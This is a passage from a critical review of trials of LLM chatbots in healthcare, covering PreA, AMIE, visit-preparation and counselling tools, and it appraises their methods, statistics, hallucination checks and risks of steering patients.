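The trial ran from February to April 2025 with 111 specialists. Staff approached people in waiting rooms and randomly assigned 2,138 of them to PreA alone, PreA with a medical assistant's help, or usual care. The analysis covered 2,069 people, 22% of them caregivers. Over a third of participants earned less than 2,000 yuan a month, and 15% had no more than a primary school education, so the sample was much less privileged than those in many studies of medical chatbots.

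All three primary endpoints favoured PreA. The table compares people who used it alone with those who did not use it. Every score is out of 5.

| Outcome | Without PreA | PreA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation length (primary) | 4.41 minutes | 3.14 minutes |
| Care coordination, rated by doctors (primary) | 1.73 | 3.69 |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients (primary) | 3.44 | 3.99 |
| Doctor's attentiveness, rated by patients | 3.36 | 3.87 |
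| Patient satisfaction | 3.41 | 3.99 |
| Acceptability of future use | 2.81 | 3.79 |

For "care coordination", doctors rated how much the report helped with the patient's care. Patients rated the specialist visit. They found their doctors more attentive even though the visits were shorter, perhaps because the doctor already knew something about them. High-income participants and those visiting paediatric departments did not report a significant gain in attentiveness.

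The group with an assistant did about as well as the group using PreA alone. Its consultations averaged 3.17 minutes, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 18 seconds shorter to about 18 seconds longer. Tao and colleagues conclude that PreA can operate autonomously, which is reasonable if it means that most of these patients could use the app without help. But the assistants guided patients through the tool and offered technical support, and a specialist saw every patient afterwards, so the comparison cannot show that PreA's medical suggestions would be safe without a doctor.

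### Where the time went

PreA shortened the average consultation by 1.27 minutes, but doctors spent longer reading and patients had to do the interview.

| | Without PreA | With PreA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor reads the report | 0.07 | 0.25 | +0.18 |
| Doctor and patient consult | 4.41 | 3.14 | −1.27 |
| **Doctor's total** | 4.48 | 3.39 | −1.09 |
| Patient answers the chatbot | 0 | 3.51 | +3.51 |
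| **Patient's total** | 4.41 | 6.65 | +2.24 |

The doctor still saves about 65 seconds per patient, or 24%, but each patient spends over two minutes more. The extra time probably inconvenienced patients little at these hospitals, because they were already in the waiting room and waits averaged more than half an hour. It would matter more to someone who had to do the interview at home or who found typing difficult.

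Doctors spent an average of 15 seconds on a report with at least eight kinds of information, so they can hardly have read it closely. Many probably looked for the summary or the suggested diagnoses. At the end of their shifts, 72 of the 111 doctors rated PreA useful for clinical decisions. Of these, 63 picked the diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features, and 56 picked the history. The suggested diagnoses may therefore have shortened visits as much as the interview did, and the trial cannot separate the two effects.

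Tao and colleagues also report that participating doctors saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar doctors outside the trial. The trial did not randomize doctors, and the time savings do not fully explain the difference of nearly four patients. In total, 1,380 patients used PreA, or about 12 per doctor. Saving 65 seconds on each would give a doctor 13 or 14 minutes, enough for three more patients if all 12 came in one shift and for fewer per shift if they did not. The confidence interval includes a difference of three, but doctors who agreed to join the trial may already have been faster. Of the doctors, 54% thought that PreA could reduce their workload.

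### Whether the report changed the doctors' notes

A doctor with three minutes per patient might adopt PreA's diagnosis without question. To look for this automation bias, Tao and colleagues took 876 clinical notes, 576 of them from patients who had used PreA, and trained a program to tell the two groups apart. If doctors were copying PreA's content or wording, the program should have been able to identify the notes of patients who had used it.

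It could not tell which notes came from PreA patients. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, was 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tossing a coin for each note would give the same score, because about two thirds of the notes came from PreA patients. The researchers found no significant differences in the recorded histories and examinations, or in the number of diagnoses, tests and treatments.

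Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt PreA's content. It is good evidence that doctors did not copy the report wholesale, which was already difficult because they read it on a phone, but weaker evidence that the report had no influence. Counting diagnoses cannot show whether a doctor replaced one diagnosis with another, and many of the notes contained little to analyse. When experts compared PreA's reports with the doctors' notes, the two agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases. The reports and notes clearly disagreed on history, diagnosis or tests in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, but in most of the remaining cases the doctor had written nothing to compare.

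The result is also hard to reconcile with the doctors' own answers. If more than half of all the doctors valued the diagnostic suggestions, one would expect some effect on their decisions. Perhaps the suggestions mostly confirmed what the doctors already thought, which could save time without changing the notes. Or they may have changed some decisions in ways the test could not detect.

Experts scored PreA's histories at 4.73 out of 5 and the doctors' at 2.93, with similar gaps for diagnoses and tests. These averages include cases where the doctor left the section blank, so they show that PreA's reports were more complete than hurried notes, but not that its diagnoses were more often correct.

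### Why training on local conversations made PreA worse

Before the trial, the researchers tested whether fine-tuning PreA on real consultations would improve it. They recorded 515 consultations in rural clinics and urban health centres across 11 provinces. They then tested the fine-tuned and original versions on 300 invented patients, and experts scored the reports without knowing which version had produced them.

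| Expert score out of 5 | PreA | PreA fine-tuned on local conversations |
|---|---|---|
| History | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Diagnosis | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Choice of tests | 4.23 | 2.21 |

The fine-tuned version reproduced the habits of overworked clinics. It left out parts of the history that guidelines recommend, sometimes including the patient's age and sex. It gave no diagnosis in 30% of the cases that needed one and suggested no tests in 39% of the cases that needed them. Its tone also became unfriendly. Both versions had the same carefully written instructions, but when the training examples conflicted with them, the fine-tuned version tended to follow the examples.

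Tao and colleagues conclude that co-design works better than collecting local data, but their experiment does not quite test this because both versions were co-designed. The result shows that this training damaged a working system. The comparison also favoured PreA somewhat, since the developers had refined it on 300 patients from the same invented set, and the same expert panels took part in development and scoring. Basu (2026), in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, reads the finding as an argument against training on raw conversations, not against all training on clinical data. Training on better conversations might give a different result.

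### Basu's criticisms of the trial

Basu, a physician and researcher in San Francisco, considers the PreA trial one of the more rigorous studies of its kind. His main objection is that two of the three primary endpoints depend on people who knew which group a patient was in. Patients knew whether they had used a chatbot, and doctors could easily tell a full report from one that gave only age and sex, although they could not tell whether an assistant had helped.

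Tao and colleagues anticipated this objection. They point out that both the ratings and the measured consultation times favoured PreA, that clinical notes did not differ between groups, and that consultations in the comparison group were of normal length. The normal length suggests that doctors did not slow down for patients without a report. The similarity of the notes is little help in judging whether patients gave generous ratings. Basu accepts that these arguments are reasonable but thinks novelty and extra attention could still explain part of the improvement. He rightly regards consultation length as the most reliable of the three outcomes, although doctors can also hurry when they know they are in a trial of a time-saving tool.

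The comparison report, which gave doctors only the patient's age and sex, is a bigger problem for the care coordination score. It fairly represented usual care at these hospitals, but almost any organised account of the patient's illness would have helped doctors more, including a paper form completed in the waiting room. Sorin and Klang suggest comparing AI interviews with a brief form like this. The rise from 1.73 to 3.69 shows that doctors like having a history, but without that comparison we can't tell whether they need an LLM to get one.

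The original paper presents this rise as a 113.1% increase. Basu prefers to describe it as a gain of about two points on a five-point scale, and the rise in ease of communication as a gain of about half a point. The percentage depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers were scored from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the increase would be 268%.

Basu also questions whether these consultations should be any shorter. He cites a review of 67 countries in which average consultation times ranged from under a minute to more than 22 minutes and were shortest in overloaded health systems like this one. Saving a minute could let a hospital see more people, or it could cut the minute in which a patient would have mentioned something important. He also worries that poorer patients could end up talking mostly to a program while richer ones keep their time with a doctor.

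The trial offers little safety evidence to answer his criticism. It had no endpoint for missed symptoms, invented findings, wrong diagnoses or later harm. Tao and colleagues told participants that PreA's advice was for reference only, and they call for larger trials with longer follow-up, but a hospital still would not know how often the report left out something that mattered. Basu wants future trials to count such errors directly.

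He adds that the technology company Tencent supplied computing resources and technical support, and that the developers are discussing commercial licences. PreA also ran on one fixed version of GPT-4o mini, now an old model. A hospital that ran PreA on a newer model might get better interviews, but the trial did not test that combination.

### AMIE in a Boston clinic

Sorin and Klang describe a study of 159 cases in which actors played patients and AMIE diagnosed them more accurately than primary care doctors did. AMIE and the doctors both had to use text chat, which is not how doctors normally talk to patients. The first study with real patients came later, at a large primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where AMIE interviewed people who had booked an appointment for an urgent problem. A physician watched every conversation live.

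The study appeared first as a preprint and then in *The Lancet* in October 2026. Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), describes it as an evaluation in a real-world clinic. The title's claim about relationships has weak support because it rests on surveys and interviews from a single-arm study.

Of 114 patients who started, 98 completed both the interview and the appointment. Eight weeks later, three doctors determined each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record without seeing AMIE's answers. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis or a very close one in 88 cases (90%). The right diagnosis was among the first three entries in 75% of cases and at the top in 56%. With so few patients, the true rate for the top entry could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 66%.

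A list that usually contains the correct diagnosis may be more useful to a doctor preparing for a visit than a single guess. But the 90% figure is partly a result of the list's length, and somebody still has to rule out the other six possibilities. In 52 of the 98 cases, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis. The diagnosis in those cases was often the clinic doctor's own judgement, and that doctor may have read AMIE's list beforehand. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in these cases than in the 46 confirmed by a test, but it was high in both groups.

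Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinic's doctors. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the doctors' plans were significantly more practical and better value for money. AMIE had only the conversation, while the doctors could examine the patient and read the medical record. Without that information, AMIE had reason to consider more illnesses and suggest more tests.

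This comparison cannot show whether AMIE is as good as a doctor working alone, because the doctors could also read AMIE's interview. The researchers cut the diagnosis lists to equal length and put the plans into the same format to hide who had written them. Even so, the evaluators made a guess in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases. That means about 70% of their guesses were right, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

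Getting the interview to the doctor was difficult. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff emailed the transcripts. Doctors returned questionnaires for only 60 visits, and in 16 of those (27%) they had no chance to read the material. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors found the material helpful for preparation in 33 of the other 44 visits. In interviews, doctors compared the summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and said they spent less of the visit collecting facts and more checking them. Some disliked having to look at each case twice, when the transcript arrived and again before the appointment.

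The preprint and the published version describe the conversations differently. The preprint described three occasions on which the supervising physician spoke to the patient about something in the chat, including one where AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, the *Lancet* paper reports one conversation with a hallucination and five in which someone added clinical information. Live Well News reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six conversations. None met the preset criteria for stopping a conversation.

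One doctor later rated a conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possible diagnosis and the patient became anxious. The preprint counted this rating but did not explain it. The problem is that AMIE showed patients a list doctors would normally keep to themselves until after an examination. A patient using AMIE might have five days to think about cancer before seeing anyone. PreA also generated possible diagnoses, but its patients saw a specialist soon afterwards, and the trial did not measure anxiety.

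The paper's conclusion in *The Lancet* is also more cautious. Hits Radio quotes the researchers as writing that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of the UK's Royal College of GPs, welcomed the study but said it could not show how safe the approach would be without such close supervision. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

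The participants differed from the clinic's usual patients. Everyone needed a laptop or desktop computer, because the supervising physician watched through a shared screen. About half of the participants were under 50, while people over 60 made more than half of the clinic's urgent visits. The researchers excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. Supervisors noticed that older patients, whose histories also take doctors the longest to collect, often took longer, partly because they typed slowly and had more illnesses and medicines to describe.

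Patients may withhold information from any chatbot they don't trust. Fewer than half of the patients agreed that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy, though most would be happy to use it again. A patient with these doubts might describe a sore throat fully but not mention heavy drinking.

### Errors between the interview and the summary

An interview can fail because the model never asks about a problem, or because the patient mentions it and the summary leaves it out. Sorin and Klang recommend checking for these two errors separately, since better questions will not fix a bad summary. They cite a test in which GPT-4 summarised 100 emergency department notes and omitted clinically relevant information in 47% of them. The test used doctors' notes and an old model, so the rate does not apply to patient interviews today.

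A summary can also change what the patient meant. If a patient says "I think this is anxiety", the report may describe "symptoms caused by anxiety", which could discourage the doctor from looking for a heart problem. Similarly, a blank answer about chest pain should not become "denies chest pain". Sorin and Klang suggest letting patients correct the summary before the doctor receives it, by voice if they prefer. They propose judging an interview mainly by the share of patients whose chief complaint is missing or wrong in the summary. To measure this, researchers would separately ask patients what they wanted to discuss, without giving the answers to the model.

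Neither the PreA trial nor the AMIE study measured this. In two suggestive cases from the AMIE study, AMIE's questions revealed a concern that differed from the reason for the visit in the record. One concern was related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. The study's rules required the researchers to exclude both patients. Physicians who read the 98 completed interviews rarely found serious gaps. They judged the family history inadequate in four, the past medical history in two and the medication history in one. But someone reading only the transcript may not notice that a patient had another worry and never got the chance to mention it.

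Small studies similarly suggest that chatbots take useful but incomplete histories. In a children's emergency department, 31 patients or caregivers gave their history to ChatGPT-4 while they waited. They and the physicians rated the summaries favourably, but some details of earlier visits were missing, and nobody used the summaries to make care decisions. At a spine clinic, a chatbot called Spine-GPT produced more complete histories on an 18-item checklist. That study was not randomized, and Sorin and Klang note that its report gives inconsistent patient numbers.

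*PCP-Bot* (Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a voice chatbot based on GPT-4o for primary care visits. Researchers without medical training acted out ten invented cases in 30 conversations, and ten physicians rated the summaries, which averaged 3.99 out of 5 for usefulness. On a separate questionnaire, the people playing patients gave the chatbot 97 for ease of use, while the physicians gave it 61 for usefulness. Real patients might find the chatbot harder to use than these researchers did.

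The study's summaries had a median length of 148 words, and physicians tended to find the longer ones more useful. But they tended to rate a summary as less relevant when the patient had talked for longer. Both correlations were modest (0.39 and −0.39) and came from only 30 conversations. A long interview may therefore need more careful selection of what to pass on. While developing P&P Care, a related chatbot for use in the community, Tao's group found that some people had trouble starting a conversation or correcting a mistake.

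A registered trial in China could help separate the effect of the history from that of the suggested diagnosis. Chitla, Cui and Li (2026), in *AI pre-consultation support in outpatient clinics*, planned to randomize about 150 specialist visits to three groups. In the first, doctors receive an AI summary of the patient's history. In the second, they also receive a proposed diagnosis and treatment plan, as part of a complete draft note. The third follows the usual process. The researchers will compare the doctors' diagnoses with an expert's and record whether doctors use, edit or discard the AI's text. This is much closer to a direct test of automation bias than PreA's comparison of notes.

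The trial was due to finish in April 2026 but has no posted results. With about 50 visits per group, it may be too small to detect the effects it was designed to measure. If consultation times vary as much as they did in the PreA trial, it could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 1.4 minutes, which is slightly larger than the difference in PreA. If doctors working without AI made the right diagnosis in 70% of visits, those working with AI would have to do so in more than 90% for the trial to be likely to detect the improvement.

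## Preparing and counselling patients before a visit or procedure

A pre-consultation chatbot collects information for the doctor. Other tools help the patient understand a scan report, work out what to ask in a 15-minute appointment or decide whether to have an operation. A tool can do one of these jobs well and another badly. For example, a patient who understands her operation may still forget to ask how soon she can drive afterwards.

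### Informing, forming questions and supporting a choice

Suppose a heart specialist later offers Joan Pryce an implanted defibrillator, a device that can stop a dangerous heart rhythm. The table uses invented risks to show how a model could help her or instead push her towards one answer.

| Aim | Support | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | "Of 100 people like you, about 20 die within five years without the device and 17 with it. A few get an infection." | "The device cuts your risk of dying by 15%." |
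| Forming questions | "You said the shocks frighten you. Shall we put that first?" | The model lists three questions of its own and leaves out the shocks |
| Supporting a choice | "You could have it now, wait or decide against it. What matters most to you?" | "Most people in your position have it." |

When a device lowers patients' risk of dying from 20 in 100 to 17 in 100, a model can truthfully say that it saves 3 people in 100 or that it cuts the risk by 15%. The 15% figure sounds like a larger benefit, and it would be the same if the risk fell from 2 in 100 to 1.7. A check for hallucinations would find no error in either statement. A model can also steer a patient by describing one option first and at greater length.

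A chatbot should steer a patient with crushing chest pain towards calling an ambulance. Steering becomes a problem when well-informed patients reasonably disagree about a decision because the best answer depends on what each of them values. Doctors influence these decisions too, but different doctors lean different ways, while a single model could push thousands of patients in the same direction.

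### Plain-language summaries

Researchers in Split, Croatia, tested whether a model could explain medical evidence as well as people do. *No overall differences in breast cancer patients' perception and comprehension* (2026) describes their randomized trial of 133 patients whose cancer had not spread to other organs. Some read summaries written by ChatGPT-4o, and the others read existing summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. Both were in Croatian and covered exercise during treatment and psychological support.

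Overall, the groups did not differ significantly on the primary endpoint, which was how strongly patients intended to use what they had read about, on a scale from 0 to 100. Nor did they differ significantly in comprehension, trust, clarity or confidence in their decision. Equivalence tests, which check whether any difference is small enough to ignore, supported equivalence for everything except confidence, but the researchers added these tests only after the trial. However, patients felt more confident about their decision after reading ChatGPT's summary on psychological support.

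This primary endpoint mixes informing with persuading. A summary that made patients more willing to exercise would score well even if they understood it less. That may do little harm with exercise, but greater willingness to have an operation would not show that patients were better informed. Every group received a summary, so the trial also can't show whether either version was better than none.

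Summarising a patient's own records is riskier, because any mistake gives the patient wrong information about their own case. In *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication*, Hasani, Richter and colleagues (2025) describe plans for two trials at the university hospital in Dresden, Germany. One of them, AI-INFOCARE, was to enrol 300 adults with an appointment to discuss neurosurgical treatment. An LLM rewrites documents such as referral letters in everyday language, and someone with medical training checks the result before the patient receives it. The comparison group has the usual consultation without a summary. The main outcome is the patient's rating of the conversation with the doctor.

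*Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Cheng, 2026) found that patients who received the summaries reported better interactions. *¿Merece la pena usar la IA para preparar al paciente* (2026), in the Spanish medical newspaper Redacción Médica, covers what appears to be the same trial. It reports that satisfaction was modestly higher and consultations modestly shorter, and that the trial did not analyse health outcomes. Patients knew whether they had received a summary, which alone could explain part of the difference in ratings.

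The human check also limits what a hospital can conclude, because the result applies only to summaries that somebody has corrected. The time spent correcting them must be subtracted from any time the shorter consultations save. The trial plan includes a more unusual measure, "autonomy support", meaning whether patients feel that the doctor respects their views and choices. This measure is more directly relevant to steering than satisfaction is.

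### Answering questions before prostate surgery

A trial at Fudan University Shanghai Cancer Center tested an LLM-based system that wrote personalised answers to patients' own questions before surgery. Zheng Liu and colleagues presented the trial at a cancer conference in February 2026, and The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* reports the results. All 268 patients had newly diagnosed prostate cancer and were scheduled for surgery to remove the prostate. The researchers collected about 13 questions per patient, and the system answered those from the AI group. The doctors who then spoke to patients face to face did not know which group each patient was in.

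| Outcome | Standard communication (130 patients) | AI-assisted (138 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's anxiety, from 0 to 21 (median) | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Doctor's workload, from 0 to 100 | 54 | 37 |
| Communication time | 19.4 minutes | 10.8 minutes |

(The ASCO Post prints "19.4 months", an obvious slip.)

On the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, a score of 5 or more indicates at least mild anxiety. The typical patient scored below 5 in the AI group and above 5 in the other group, which is a large difference for a few written answers. One reason for caution is that the GAD-7 covers how people have felt over the past two weeks. If patients filled it in soon after the conversation, their answers mostly covered the time before it.

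The researchers also assigned patients to groups by room rather than individually. Patients who share a room talk to each other, and one very anxious man can unsettle the rest, so 268 patients in shared rooms provide less information than 268 in separate rooms would. An analysis that ignored this would make the results look more certain than they are.

The time saved may also be smaller than it looks. The team wants to send unsuitable questions to doctors in future to reduce "manual review", which suggests that people were checking the AI's answers. If the 10.8 minutes don't include that work, part of the burden has only moved to someone else.

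These men already had a date for surgery, so the trial tested whether the AI could inform and reassure them, not whether it could help them make a decision. Reassurance before an operation is valuable, but a chatbot would also reduce anxiety by playing down the risk of incontinence. The reported outcomes include illness perception and satisfaction, but not whether patients understood what the operation might do to them. An exploratory analysis found that the AI's answers reduced anxiety even before a doctor had spoken to the patient. That makes checking understanding more important, because a hospital might be tempted to shorten the conversation in which the doctor would notice a misunderstanding.

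### Google's visit-preparation trial

The trial by Tan and colleagues is the most detailed test of whether a chatbot can help patients form questions. It ran in the Google Health app from November 2025 to May 2026 and compared three chatbots that looked the same to users. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their system prompts. Two were structured to follow the five steps, and the third was plain. The researchers randomly assigned four people to a structured chatbot for every one they assigned to the plain one. The main analysis combined the two structured groups and compared them with the plain group.

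With the structured prompts, the chatbot first asked what type of doctor the patient was going to see. It then helped identify the three most important questions for the visit and prompted the patient to think about what might come up afterwards, such as side effects or a treatment that doesn't work. The version with shorter answers was designed to finish in 10 to 15 turns and keep each reply under 70 words.

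After the conversation, patients filled in a survey. Three primary care doctors, who did not know the study's design, reviewed a sample of the completed conversations. The table shows the share of conversations rated 4 or 5 out of 5. For the doctors, a conversation counted only if they rated every relevant step 4 or 5.

| Outcome | Plain chatbot | Structured chatbots | Difference in percentage points |
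|---|---|---|---|
| Patient felt prepared | 57.0% | 73.8% | +16.8 |
| Patient knew what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% | +14.3 |
| Patient expected to make the most of the visit | 69.6% | 81.4% | +11.8 |
| Patient was satisfied with the tool | 62.0% | 74.0% | +12.0 |
| Doctor found the preparation comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% | +16.6 |
| Doctor found that it fitted the patient | 90.4% | 98.9% | +8.5 |
| Doctor found it safe | 96.4% | 93.7% | −2.7 (not significant) |

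The paper's abstract describes the gain in comprehensiveness as a "16.6% higher rate", but it is 16.6 percentage points, or a relative gain of about 33%. The samples were fairly small, especially for the plain chatbot. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in preparedness, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 5 to 29 percentage points, so the benefit could be slight or very large.

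The plain chatbot's prompt required a running summary and suggested "Questions to Ask Your Doctor" as one of the headings. An ordinary chatbot used at home wouldn't be given that heading unless the user asked for it. This may explain why doctors rated the list of topics as comprehensive about equally often with both kinds of chatbot (88.5% and 89.0%). The structured chatbots' topics fit the patient's own situation more often, and their lead might have been bigger if the plain chatbot had lacked the heading.

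Doctors judged five conversations with the structured chatbots to be fully useful but not fully reliable, the combination most likely to mislead a patient. All five came from the version with shorter answers. Five cases are too few to show that shorter answers are dangerous, though a 70-word limit leaves less room for a warning.

### From 5,960 people to 59 visits

Most of the people whom Tan and colleagues randomized do not appear in the results.

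| Stage | Total | Plain chatbot | Structured chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| People randomized | 5,960 | about 1,190 | about 4,770 |
| People who started | 1,656 | 321 | 1,335 |
| People analysed | 802 | 135 | 667 |
| Conversations analysed | 866 | 141 | 725 |
| Conversations with a survey | 460 | 79 | 381 |
| Conversations with a follow-up survey after 14 days | 95 | 22 | 73 |
| Follow-ups from people who had seen a clinician | 59 | 13 | 46 |

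(The two approximate figures come from the planned ratio between the groups.)

The largest loss of participants was the roughly 72% who never started. This loss is the least worrying for the comparison because these people had not yet seen a chatbot, so their assigned version is unlikely to have put them off. It does limit who the results apply to, since the remaining participants were Android users who wanted help with a visit, joined a study and then started it.

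The researchers later excluded conversations that were empty, unrelated to health, started outside the intended part of the app or about an excluded condition such as pregnancy. This removed 63% of conversations with the plain chatbot and 54% of those with the structured ones. The chatbot itself could have affected these exclusions, because one that opens with a clear question may well draw more people into a real conversation. If so, the structured group kept some half-interested users of the kind the plain group lost, and the two groups were no longer alike.

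There is some sign of this in the visits people were preparing for. Specialist appointments made up 35.2% of conversations with the structured chatbots and 22.7% with the plain one. But a language model inferred the visit type from each conversation, and only the structured chatbots were told to ask about it, so part of the gap may be because their conversations stated the visit type more often. The main differences in preparedness and satisfaction remained after Tan and colleagues adjusted for visit type and other factors.

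Only 53% of the analysed conversations were followed by a completed survey, with similar rates in both groups. If everyone who skipped the survey had felt unprepared, the shares who felt prepared would be 39% and 32%, and the 7-point difference would no longer be statistically significant. That assumption is too pessimistic, since satisfied people also skip surveys, but it shows how much the main result depends on those who replied.

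The follow-up survey provides almost no evidence about what happened at the appointment. Of those who had seen a clinician, 33 of 46 in the structured group and 9 of 13 in the plain group said they had raised their prepared topics. The confidence interval for the difference runs from about 26 points lower to 31 points higher in the structured group. The trial therefore provides reasonable evidence that a structured chatbot makes willing users feel better prepared than a plain one does, but whether it leads to better appointments is unknown.

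### Why doctors' and patients' ratings did not match

Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between any of the patients' survey answers and any of the doctors' ratings of the conversations. They conclude that patients' sense of being helped and clinical quality "operate along independent dimensions".

Their test does not support so strong a conclusion. They checked whether each correlation was significantly above 0.3, their threshold for a moderate relationship, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. None was, but many weaker correlations could still exist. Nearly all the estimates lay between −0.3 and 0.3.

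The ratings also had little room to correlate, because doctors gave most conversations high marks for safety and appropriateness. Where both kinds of rating existed, every summary received the top score for safety, so those scores could not correlate with anything. Only one of the three doctors rated each conversation, so any differences in how strictly they scored would have made a real pattern harder to detect. The doctors also did not rate conversations that patients abandoned, which probably included some of the worst.

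Even with better data, patients and doctors would probably give different ratings because they judge different things. A patient knows whether she feels ready to speak up, but a doctor reading the transcript can only guess. The doctor can see that the chatbot failed to warn her about a dangerous symptom, while she may be satisfied because she doesn't know she needed a warning. A clinic that monitors its chatbot only through satisfaction scores could miss such failures for a long time.

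### Teaching patients to use a chatbot

*A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes P&P Care, a chatbot for communities in China with few doctors. Like PreA, it was built on GPT-4o mini. Older people in particular told the developers that they did not know how to start a conversation with it. One worried about giving the wrong information and ruining the consultation. The developers therefore made video lessons of up to 30 seconds each on how to start a conversation, manage its length, choose what to discuss and end it.

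In March 2025 the researchers randomized 2,202 people in 11 provinces, of whom 2,113 completed the trial. All participants recalled their recent illnesses and then talked to the chatbot. One group also had the lessons beforehand. Reviewers who did not know which group each participant was in read the conversations and scored how aware participants were of their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 out of 5 with the lessons and 2.34 without, a difference of 0.61 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.51 to 0.71).

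Both groups used P&P Care, so the trial tests the lessons and cannot show whether people were better off with the chatbot than without it. The researchers had ruled out a group receiving ordinary care because there were too few doctors, and those they approached were reluctant to have their consultations recorded.

It is also unclear what the lessons improved. The paper calls the reviewers' score "objective" awareness, but reviewers could judge only what participants typed or said. People who had the lessons had conversations about 22% longer, which gave reviewers more to judge. Participants' ratings of their own awareness hardly differed between the groups (3.79 and 3.72). Perhaps the lessons corrected people's overconfidence, as Li and colleagues suggest, or perhaps they only taught people to say more of what they already knew. A short quiz some days later could help distinguish the two.

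Either effect would be useful, because participants in Bean and colleagues' study often left out important symptoms. A few half-minute videos also cost very little. But the benefit was smaller in rural areas, where the need is greatest, than in urban ones (0.53 points versus 0.73). The team could not check who had watched the lessons. Another LLM component helped the chatbot respond to the requests that the lessons taught people to make, so the videos may not account for all of the benefit.

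The paper also compares P&P Care with ordinary care, using 110 recorded consultations at clinics and 110 from a telemedicine site. Doctors rated the chatbot's diagnoses after the lessons at 4.13 out of 5, compared with 2.86 for the clinics. This comparison was not randomized, and the recordings were easy to tell apart from chatbot conversations. In 39.1% of the clinic visits, the clinician examined the patient, for instance by listening to the chest. A transcript contains little of what the clinician learned that way, so a rating based on text favours the chatbot.

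### The "100% hallucination-free" figure

Li and colleagues report that all of P&P Care's answers were safe and free of hallucinations, in 1,200 simulated conversations and again in the trial. The system's design explains much of this result. Before an answer reached the patient, it had to pass two automatic checks:

- a safety filter looked for harmful content;
- a program called SelfCheckGPT estimated how likely the answer was to be a hallucination.

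If an answer failed, the model wrote a new one, up to three times, and after that the system sent a substitute reply.

SelfCheckGPT tests an answer by having the model answer the same question several more times and measuring how far the other versions contradict it, on the assumption that a model tends to repeat what it has learned and vary what it makes up. This catches many inventions, but the method doesn't look anything up, so if the model has learned something false, it will repeat the error each time and the answer will pass. P&P Care also accepted any answer with an average contradiction probability below 0.5, which is not a strict limit.

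The researchers then evaluated the answers with automatic and human checks. If the automatic checks relied on the same filter, a score of 100% was guaranteed, because the filter had already removed every answer that would have failed. The paper does not report how many answers the filter removed. A clinic would learn more about the underlying model from the rejection rate than from the final score.

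The human check is better evidence, but it covered more than 21,000 turns of conversation. The reviewers had also helped develop the chatbot, and only one reviewer assessed each conversation. Someone reading a transcript can spot a wrong dose but may miss a plausible statement that is false for this patient. Even if the count of zero is right, the rule of three puts the upper limit at about one affected conversation in 700. It would be fairer to report that the reviewers found no affected conversations than to imply that there were none.

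### Consent and genetic counselling

Patients have to give informed consent before an operation or a research study, meaning they agree after understanding the risks and alternatives. In *Quality of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Versus Conventional Informed Consent Documents in Shoulder Surgery*, Leonidou (2026) had ChatGPT write consent documents for four shoulder operations. Twenty surgeons who didn't know the source of each document compared them with standard ones from a website that the British Orthopaedic Association supports.

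The surgeons rated ChatGPT's documents higher for clinical accuracy and suitability for use, and the standard ones higher for communicating risk. Ratings for completeness did not differ significantly. Results varied by operation: ChatGPT's documents scored higher for one type of shoulder replacement and lower for two other procedures. The differences were modest, but risk is the part of a consent document that is most important for a patient to understand. No patients took part, so the study can't show which documents they would have understood better.

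*AI meets informed consent* identifies a lack of solutions for clinical trials that are both personalised and practical on a large scale. Researchers have used GPT-4 to summarise trial consent forms and write multiple-choice questions about them. A quiz is a sensible addition because a signature doesn't show that the patient has understood the form. But if one model writes both the summary and the quiz, it may leave the same risk out of both. Staff could avoid this by writing the questions about serious risks themselves.

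Genetic counselling used chatbots before LLMs. A genetic counsellor explains what a test could reveal, such as an inherited cancer risk, and what the result might mean for relatives. Counsellors are traditionally non-directive, meaning they avoid telling people whether to have the test. Early chatbots such as Gia (Genetic Information Assistant) followed a script written by experts, and patients mostly replied by choosing from a menu.

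The BRIDGE trial, published in 2024, randomly assigned about 3,000 patients at two US health systems to a scripted chatbot or standard care. All had a family history that qualified them for a genetic assessment of their cancer risk. Similar proportions in both groups completed the information stage and went on to have a test. This suggests that a chatbot can do some of the routine explaining without discouraging patients, which matters because genetic counsellors are scarce.

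A scripted chatbot cannot hallucinate, and a hospital can approve every sentence before a patient sees it. However, it handles unforeseen questions poorly, such as whether a test could affect an adopted sister. An LLM can attempt an answer, but nobody has approved that answer, and it could lean towards testing in one conversation and away from it in the next. Trials of scripted chatbots therefore provide little evidence about the safety of LLMs in the same job, and there is not yet comparable evidence for LLMs in genetic counselling. A cautious design would keep the script for the essential facts and use an LLM only for the patient's further questions, with a counsellor available for those about the decision to test.

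### How a prompt can steer

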